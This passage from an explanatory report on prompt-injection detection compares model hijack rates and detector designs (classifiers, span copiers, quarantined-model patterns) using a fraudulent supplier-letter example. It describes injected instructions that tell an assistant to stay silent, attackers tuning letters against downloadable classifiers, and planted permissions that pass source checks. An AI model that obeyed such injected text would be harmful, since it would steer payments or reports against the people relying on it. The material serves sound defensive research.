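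I(φ(*x*); *z*) ≫ I(intent(*x*); *z*)

where I, the mutual information, measures how much one thing reveals about another. If every attack in the training data comes at the end of a prompt, a model can label the data perfectly by distrusting whatever comes last. It never has to learn what an attack is trying to do.

The study measured false alarms in reading models and did not test span-restricted detectors. But a detector trained on the same kind of examples could easily learn the same shortcuts. It might flag "Please pay within 30 days" because it is a request at the end of a letter, and miss an injected instruction with unusual placement and wording. The trained copying models in the previous section failed on a style of attack missing from their training, which fits this explanation.

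### How hijackable are current models?

In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched a public tracker that compares the leading models. iAfrica reports that attackers compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3 per cent of the time within 15 attacks, and that Gemini 4 Carbon, at 2.5 per cent, and Anthropic's models were close behind. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL was at the other end, at 94.3 per cent. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports 64.7 per cent for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro.

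Open-weight models were generally more vulnerable than closed ones. A company that wants to keep its letters in-house will often run an open-weight model on its own machines, so it may be choosing its detector from the more vulnerable group. However, the tracker measures how often attacks redirect agents, not how often they silence detectors.

Two system cards from Anthropic give more detailed results from an earlier version of Gray Swan's tests. In July the benchmark had 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks, which Gray Swan had selected because they worked on several models. Within fifteen attempts, 2.0 per cent of the attacks succeeded against Opus 5 and 20.0 per cent against OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol. By September the benchmark had grown to 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks. On the new set, the system card for Fable 5.1 reports success rates of 4.8 per cent against Opus 5 and 1.0 per cent against Fable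 5.1. The rates for most models from other companies were between 24 and 53 per cent.

Opus 5's rate more than doubled in two months, and the main change was in the attacks, so these figures go out of date quickly even when the model stays the same. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, reports results similar to or better than Opus 5's on every prompt injection test in it.

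The results also depend on what the agent is doing. Attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded within fifteen attempts 4.1 per cent of the time when it operated a computer through the screen, 0.3 per cent of the time when it was coding, and never when it was using tools. Fable 5.1 did much worse in a different coding test, where 9.26 per cent of individual attempts by Gray Swan's automated attacker succeeded. The attacker had practised on the same 40 scenarios against earlier Claude models. Part of the 9.26 per cent may be due to the older Opus 4.8, which took over whenever a safety filter blocked a request.

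Anthropic also tested its prompt injection probes, which inspect incoming data for what look like injected instructions before the model acts on it. The probes are detectors, although they do not return spans. With them on, the success rate against Fable 5.1 fell from 9.26 to 2.05 per cent of attempts. The attacker still succeeded at least once in 18 of the 40 scenarios, because it had 200 attempts at each.

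### Why fifteen tries are not fifteen independent chances

If each try has an independent 0.2 per cent chance of success, an attacker should succeed at least once in fifteen tries with probability 1 − 0.998¹⁵, or 3.0 per cent. Opus 5's measured figure in July was 2.0 per cent. The table gives the same comparison for other models, in per cent.

| Model and test | One try | Fifteen tries if independent | Fifteen tries as measured |
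|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, July | 0.2 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, July | 0.5 | 7.2 | 5.5 |
| GPT 5.6 Sol, July | 3.1 | 38 | 20.0 |
| Claude Fable 5, September | 0.6 | 8.6 | 6.5 |
| Claude Opus 5, September | 0.4 | 5.8 | 4.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, September | 0.1 | 1.5 | 1.0 |

Rounding could explain the gap in the last row, but not in the others. The gap also grows with the number of tries. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that attacks on an older model succeeded 4.7 per cent of the time on a single attempt, 33.6 per cent within ten attempts and 63 per cent within a hundred. If the attempts had been independent, the rates would have been 38 per cent within ten and 99 per cent within a hundred.

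The measured figures are lower because the chance of success is not the same everywhere. Let *q* be the chance that one attempt works in a given situation, meaning a particular task with a particular kind of attack. The one-try rate is the average of *q* over all situations, E[*q*]. The rate for *k* tries is

E[1 − (1 − *q*)ᵏ] ≤ 1 − (1 − E[*q*])ᵏ

and the two sides are equal only if *q* is the same in every situation. The reason is that extra tries add little where *q* is already high, and nothing where it is zero.

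For example, suppose that attacks work 6 per cent of the time in one situation out of 30 and never in the other 29. The average over all 30 is 0.2 per cent, as for Opus 5. Fifteen tries would succeed 60 per cent of the time in the weak situation, or 2.0 per cent on average over all 30. These numbers are invented, and other mixtures would give the same result, but Anthropic's July tests contain a real case that is even more lopsided. The automated attacker made 200 attempts at each of 14 computer-use scenarios, and 0.54 per cent of them succeeded. All of those successes, about 15 in 2,800 attempts, were in a single scenario. If every scenario had been equally vulnerable, the same number of successes would have broken about nine of the 14.

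The average can be low even if the model fails repeatedly in one situation. If the company's letters fall into such a situation, its risk over fifteen attempts is closer to 60 per cent than to 2. If a detector's failures cluster in the same way, a letter that gets past it once will probably get past it again, at every company that uses it.

Attackers still benefit from repeated attempts, since fifteen tries raised the success rate against Opus 5 tenfold. A single-try success rate is therefore a poor guide to the risk, but it was often the only figure available. In June 2026 VentureBeat compared the safety documents of four developers and found that only Anthropic showed how the success rate rises with repeated attempts. OpenAI gave a single score, and Google published no injection test.

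This arithmetic assumes that *q* stays fixed while the attacker keeps trying. An adaptive attacker changes the wording after each failure, so *q* can rise, and the figure for independent attempts is then no longer an upper limit. Willison (2026) describes an agent on Claude Opus 4.6 that resisted 6,000 attempts to make it misbehave through email. If the attempts had been independent and equally strong, the success rate would be below about 0.05 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. Willison is impressed by the progress but points out that 6,000 failures do not mean the next attempt is guaranteed to fail, and still advises against systems in which an injection could do irreversible damage.

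### Detectors that follow no instructions

Some detectors have no instructions to override. A token labeller computes the probability that each token belongs to an injection. An embedding score such as CAD's measures how much a sentence changes the meaning of the document. A rule searches for a phrase or a suspicious structure in the file. If the supplier's letter contains an instruction to report nothing, a labeller labels its tokens like any others. The labeller does not carry out the instruction, though the instruction can still shift the probabilities of the words around it.

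Such detectors can still be fooled. Shi and colleagues tested a classifier from the security company ProtectAI, built on the small language model DeBERTa, which gives one verdict for each text. On AgentDojo, it missed 22.03 per cent of the contaminated data, even though nobody had designed the attacks to evade it, and flagged 28.41 per cent of the clean data. With the classifier in place, the agent completed 29.73 per cent of its tasks under attack, compared with 64.27 per cent with no defence. GPT-4.1 missed far less contaminated data and flagged far less clean data, although an attacker could in principle give it instructions.

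| Type of detector | Can the document command it? | How it typically fails |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted model that copies out passages | Yes | Follows the document, or sees nothing wrong with an innocent-looking request |
| Known-answer detection | Yes, by design | Passes unfamiliar injections as clean |
| Token labeller or classifier | No | Relies on surface cues from its training data |
| Embedding score | No | Overlooks an injection that resembles the rest of the document |
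| Phrase list | No | Misses any new wording |
| Scan of the file's structure | No | Ignores instructions in ordinary visible text |

An attacker can command a model in ordinary language, and a line that works on one model may work on others. Fooling a classifier usually takes trial and error on that classifier or a very similar one. If anyone can download the classifier, though, a fraudster can test as many versions of the letter as necessary at home and send only the one that passes.

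A company could run both kinds of detector and hold a letter if either raises an alarm. Their failures should overlap less than those of two prompted models, because a line that fools the prompted model has no special effect on the classifier. Running both would also produce more false alarms. If the AgentDojo rate carried over, the ProtectAI classifier alone would flag about 2,800 of every 10,000 clean letters, and the clerk would soon stop checking the alarms. A classifier with a rate of about 1 per cent, which AlignSentinel reached in its developers' tests, would add at most about 100 false alarms.

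## What should be done with a passage once it has been returned?

The check against the reference text confirms where a passage's words came from, but it doesn't show whether they are true or whether their author has any authority over the reader. If the fraudster wrote in the letter that the bank had confirmed the account, that false claim would pass. The software should therefore label the quotation "found in the letter" rather than "verified", which a clerk may take to mean that somebody has verified the account.

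### A false permission with a genuine source

*TEXT2NGAC* (Habib, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how planted text gets past a check of this kind. Its pipeline of language models converts an organisation's written rules on who may view or change which records into permissions that a computer can enforce. Each permission must include a reference to its source sentence. When the researchers added random permissions with no source sentence, the check caught every one.

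They then planted 24 sentences in the description of a conference-management system. Some granted a false permission outright, while others did so indirectly or contained an instruction to the model. The pipeline extracted the permission the attacker wanted from 16 of the 24, though with so few sentences, all from one field, the true rate could be anywhere from about 47 to 82 per cent. It produced a well-formed permission of some kind from 19. The check accepts all 19, and would accept similar permissions in any sample, because it tests only whether a permission traces back to a sentence in the document.

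Habib and colleagues suggest controlling who can edit a document before the pipeline reads it, or having an expert review each permission beside its source sentence. The expert can ask who wrote the sentence and whether that person was entitled to grant access, which string comparison cannot do.

### Four uses of a returned passage

| What the system does with the passage | If the passage is honest | If the passage is an attack |
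|---|---|---|
| Deletes it from the reading model's copy | The user loses information | The instruction is gone, but so is the warning sign, unless the system keeps a record |
| Marks it as suspicious and leaves it in place | Little changes | The model may obey it anyway |
| Shows it to a person | The person loses time | The person may believe it, or approve it out of habit |
| Stores it as a value that the planning model can move but not read | Little changes | The value may be false |

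#### Deleting it

PromptArmor deletes any passage its detector returns. Shi and colleagues prefer this to rejecting the whole text because the agent can then continue with the user's task. In their tests under attack, the agent completed 72 per cent of its tasks with GPT-4.1 as the detector, up from 64 per cent with no defence. With GPT-3.5, which flagged 11 per cent of clean data, it completed only 51 per cent. Attacks succeeded much less often with either detector, but GPT-3.5's deletions probably removed information that the agent needed.

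Deletion also lets an attacker who can steer the detector remove legitimate text. Suppose the company and the supplier edit a contract together, and one clause requires confirmation by phone before any change of bank details. A fraudster with access to the file adds a line that makes the detector return this clause. The clause is a verbatim span, so the code accepts and deletes it. The assistant may then tell the clerk that the contract contains no such requirement.

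The code can limit the damage by storing the original and leaving a visible placeholder where each passage was. The placeholder also keeps the text on either side from joining into a sentence that nobody wrote.

#### When planted text sounds professional

None of the four uses helps if the detector doesn't return the passage. In *PARSE*, Pai (2026) tested planted text that imitates the language around it. The 122 test documents were extracts of up to 500 words from real company filings, US government rules, medical and scientific abstracts, and reports on software failures. For each one, a language model wrote a passage that served a malicious goal in the vocabulary of the field. Such passages are hard to pick out because "shall" also appears in honest regulations, and honest companies also write about what management expects.

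PARSE rewrites suspicious sentences instead of deleting them:

1. A model decides whether the document contains much directive language. If not, the document gets a simple paraphrase and skips the remaining steps, which happened to 59 per cent of them.
2. A model scores each sentence from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to be an injection, and lists the facts in the document.
3. Another model rewrites sentences that score 0.6 or more heavily and those between 0.3 and 0.6 lightly. It leaves the rest as they are.
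4. A checker confirms that every listed fact is still there, and requests one more attempt if not.

Attacks succeeded on 19 of the 122 documents (15.6 per cent) with PARSE and on 31 (25.4 per cent) without it. The agent completed 86.9 per cent of its legitimate tasks with PARSE, down from 91.8 per cent without it. The reduction in attacks was not statistically significant after Pai corrected for testing seven defences.

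In the documents with surviving records, only 42 per cent of the planted sentences scored 0.6 or more. A system that deleted every sentence with such a score would have left more than half of the planted sentences in place, though it would have deleted none of the 104 honest sentences containing words such as "shall" or "must".

Pai also points out an untested weakness. If the model in step 2 lists a planted statement as a fact, step 4 preserves it. Any system that protects selected passages from change has this problem, including one that protects exact quotations.

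Rewriting can also lose details that a reader needs. Paraphrasing every document barely reduced attacks, to 24.6 per cent, and turned one company's precise sales figures into "substantial revenue growth". When code removes only an exact span, the figures elsewhere in the document do not change.

#### Marking it

A system can leave the passage in the text and tell the reading model not to obey it. Researchers have mostly tested a broader version, often called spotlighting, which marks all outside content. In tests by Shi and colleagues, marking data with delimiters lowered attack success only from 54.5 to 51.5 per cent. *SPILLWAY* (Lim, Chang and Lee, 2026) found a similarly small drop, from 30.5 to 28.3 per cent, averaged over three models and four AgentDojo settings. With one of the models, attacks on banking tasks succeeded more often.

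Pai's results were better. Marking lowered attack success from 25.4 to 18.9 per cent, although this difference was not significant after correction either. The agent completed as many tasks as it did without a defence. Marking therefore offers weak protection, but it does little harm when the passage turns out to be benign.

Marking a single flagged passage might work better than marking the whole document, because it gives the model more specific information, but none of these studies tested that. The mark would still be text in the same sequence, and Ye and colleagues found that the style of a text can outweigh its label.

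#### Showing it to a person

A clerk can compare the new account with the old one and telephone the supplier. Getting the clerk to look carefully each time is harder. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that both Perplexity and Anthropic identify approval fatigue as a core weakness, in which users get used to confirmation prompts and start approving them without scrutiny. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), an analysis of 290 incident reports, user review contributed to 105 incidents, 80 of which involved automatic approval. Some users switch on automatic approval because they would otherwise have to answer hundreds of prompts per session.

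More human review can make a system less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats a reviewer's attention as a limited budget and describes a guard that gets a worse outcome by sending more actions to a person. This result comes from modelling, not from an experiment with people. An attacker could also exhaust the reviewer on purpose by sending many letters that trigger alarms.

Experts can disagree about flagged passages even after reading them in context. For *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention*, Etteib, Lunghi and Bissyandé (2026) scanned 134,934 skills, packages of instructions that people download for their AI agents. A small model picked the five spans in each skill that received the most attention, and a larger one judged them. Two of the researchers then read the 359 flagged skills in full. They confirmed 131 as malicious, classed 80 as security tools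 that could also help an attacker, and found 27 false alarms, several of them skills that warn users about malware. They could not agree on the other 121.

The paper's precision of 83 per cent excludes the security tools and the disputed skills. The reviewers confirmed 36 per cent of all the flagged skills as malicious. Skills are harder to judge than letters because a skill consists entirely of instructions.

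What the person sees also matters. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) notes that the information needed to judge an action may lie outside the action itself. A payment to a supplier looks ordinary unless the clerk also sees that the account number is new and the same letter contains an instruction to an AI assistant.

The person must also approve the exact action. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) uses machine-checked proofs to compare agent designs. In one example, a user's approval lets the agent send one message but does not fix its contents. An injected instruction can make the agent use that approval to send private data instead of the user's reply. If the approval covers the exact text, the agent can send only that text.

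#### Holding it as a value

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe the dual-model pattern, which Willison proposed in 2023. A planning model receives the user's request, plans the steps and can use tools, but never reads untrusted text. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text and has no tools. Its answers go into named variables, which the planning model can pass from step to step without seeing their contents. An ordinary program, the orchestrator, fills in the contents when a tool runs.

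Suppose the clerk asks for the delivery dates to be added to the calendar. The planning model writes two steps. The first has the quarantined model find the dates and store them as DATES, and the second creates calendar entries from DATES. Sentence 8 reaches only the quarantined model, which cannot act on it. The planning model writes its plan without reading the letter, so nothing in the letter can change the sequence of steps.

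The letter can still determine what the variables contain. If the clerk asks the assistant to pay the supplier at the account in the letter, ACCOUNT will hold the fraudster's number, and the orchestrator will pay the fraudster while carrying out the plan correctly. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a hiring assistant whose planning model writes a summary with blanks, such as a candidate's years of experience. A quarantined model fills the blanks from the CV, and text in the CV can cause it to report too many years. They suggest that showing the user the source of each value could help. The employer could then see that the figure comes from a hidden line, but the source would not reveal a false claim made in visible text.

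A quarantined model that writes freely can also do harm through its text. If it drafts a reply to an email, an attacker may get it to encode sensitive data in the draft or include an injected instruction for a colleague's assistant. Restricting its output to spans of the email would keep out data from elsewhere, but not an instruction already in the email. This is an inference from the two designs, not a test result. Dongol notes that a corrupted answer may depend on everything the query passes to the quarantined model, including secrets, so the query should pass only the email.

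*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) notes that the pattern cannot handle tasks whose steps appear only in the untrusted data. For example, if the clerk asks the assistant to follow the supplier's returns procedure, the planning model cannot write a plan without reading the letter.

CaMeL, a system built on the pattern, addresses false values. It records where each value came from and who may read it, and checks this information whenever a tool runs (*CaMeLoT*, 2026). A company could then require the account number for a payment to come from its own supplier records. The tool would refuse ACCOUNT because it came from the letter, even if no one recognised the letter as fraudulent.

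### Separating the text from the target

In SPILLWAY, Lim and colleagues achieve something similar without a planning model by separating the decision about what text the reading model sees from the decision about which recipients, accounts or files the agent may act on.

Fixed rules clean the text by replacing forged conversation turns, claims that a payee's account has changed, and passages that address the agent about its task. The system keeps the removed spans as evidence.

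A second set of rules checks each action before it takes effect. The agent may act on a target the user named. A target that appears only in data the agent has read must come from a typed field, such as the sender field of an email, and must not also appear in free text. A few more rules cover targets the user indicated indirectly. A local model may reconsider a refusal, but never when the target lies inside a removed span.

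The fraudster's account number appears only in the free text of sentence 7, so the check would block a payment to it unless the clerk had typed the number into the request. Rewording the sentence would not help the fraudster, because the check doesn't depend on the wording.

None of AgentDojo's 2,847 standard attacks redirected an action under SPILLWAY, while an average of 30.5 per cent succeeded against agents with no defence. On the smallest of the three models, the check on targets alone stopped every attack. Cleaning the text mainly made the agent more useful. In two of the four settings, it raised the share of tasks completed under attack by about 10 percentage points, because an agent that never reads the attacker's instruction doesn't start following it.

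The removed spans were also useful after removal, because without them the local model approved a transfer to the attacker's account when the user had asked the agent to pay a bill.

Lim and colleagues replayed attacks from earlier work, and none were adapted to SPILLWAY. In one set, two of 144 attacks optimised against a different defence succeeded. The check also covers only targets, and a false statement in a summary has no recipient or account, so only the cleaning rules protect the clerk from sentence 8. Those rules might also remove sentence 7, since it announces a new account. The system would then have to show the clerk what it removed, or the clerk would never hear about the change.

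### How many alarms would be real?

Whether to delete a returned passage or send it for review depends on how many alarms are false. Suppose a company runs PromptArmor on 1,000,000 documents, of which 100 contain an injected instruction, and gets the rates reported with GPT-4.1, 0.56 per cent false positives and 0.13 per cent false negatives. It would catch nearly all 100 but also flag about 5,600 clean documents (999,900 × 0.0056).

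Precision, the share of alarms that are real, is

π(1 − β) / [π(1 − β) + (1 − π)α]

where π is the share of contaminated documents, α the false positive rate and β the false negative rate. Here it is 99.87/5,699, or about 1.8 per cent. Missing fewer attacks could hardly improve it, since the detector already finds almost all of them. For half of the alarms to be real, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.01 per cent.

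The calculation applies rates that Shi and colleagues measured on the results of tool calls, and the rates may be quite different for letters or contracts. Even on the same test, GPT-4o flagged only 0.07 per cent of clean data, which would mean about 700 false alarms and a precision of 12.5 per cent.

The share of contaminated documents matters even more. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari and Acharya, 2026) found injected instructions on about 11,700 pages among 1.2 billion web addresses, or roughly 10 per million. The Duke study found them in at least 1 per cent of CVs. The table applies PromptArmor's GPT-4.1 rates to a million documents of each kind.

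| Contaminated documents per million | Real alarms | False alarms | Precision (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (web pages) | 10 | 5,600 | 0.2 |
| 100 (the example above) | 100 | 5,599 | 1.8 |
| 10,000 (CVs) | 9,987 | 5,544 | 64 |

Other detectors lose precision too as injections become rarer. In *PIDS-Bench* (2026), a detector that ranked injections above harmless inputs almost perfectly had a precision of 89 per cent when one input in ten was an injection, and 7 per cent when one in a thousand was. Precision also depends on the kind of clean input. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) reports that, when 2 per cent of cases were attacks, one detector's precision was 11.7 per cent on ordinary clean cases and 3.9 per cent on difficult ones. Invoices full of legitimate instructions are probably among the difficult cases.

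### Deletion or review

For CVs, the precision of 64 per cent is high enough to justify having a person review the returned passages. Review is also more informative than deletion, because an employer will want to know that an applicant hid an instruction.

Reviewing every alarm from the million documents with 100 attacks would take 190 hours at two minutes each, or just under two hours per real attack. A company that has lost money to invoice fraud might pay for that. But the reviewer would see about 56 legitimate passages for each planted one, enough to cause approval fatigue.

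Automatic deletion would remove a passage from about 5,600 legitimate documents without notifying anyone. Some of these passages would probably be payment terms, so the clerk could miss a deadline and have no reason to suspect the software.

A better default is to withhold the passage from the reading model, leave a placeholder in the summary and let the clerk open the original. If the passage is legitimate, the clerk can read it with one click if they need it. A hijacked detector can still withhold a legitimate clause, but the clerk can see that something is missing.

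The company can then require review only when an alarm coincides with an action that is hard to undo. Suppose 1 per cent of the clean documents and 50 of the 100 contaminated ones ask for a payment to a new account. If clean documents that ask for such a payment trigger false alarms at the same rate as other clean documents, the reviewer gets about 56 false alarms and 50 real ones. In practice, letters about new accounts may trigger false alarms more often, but the number would still be far below 5,600.

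The clerk reviewing the supplier's letter should see sentences 7 and 8 in their original positions, the account number already on file, and the exact payment awaiting approval. The clerk should confirm the account by calling the phone number on file, because the fraudster may also have changed the one in the letter.
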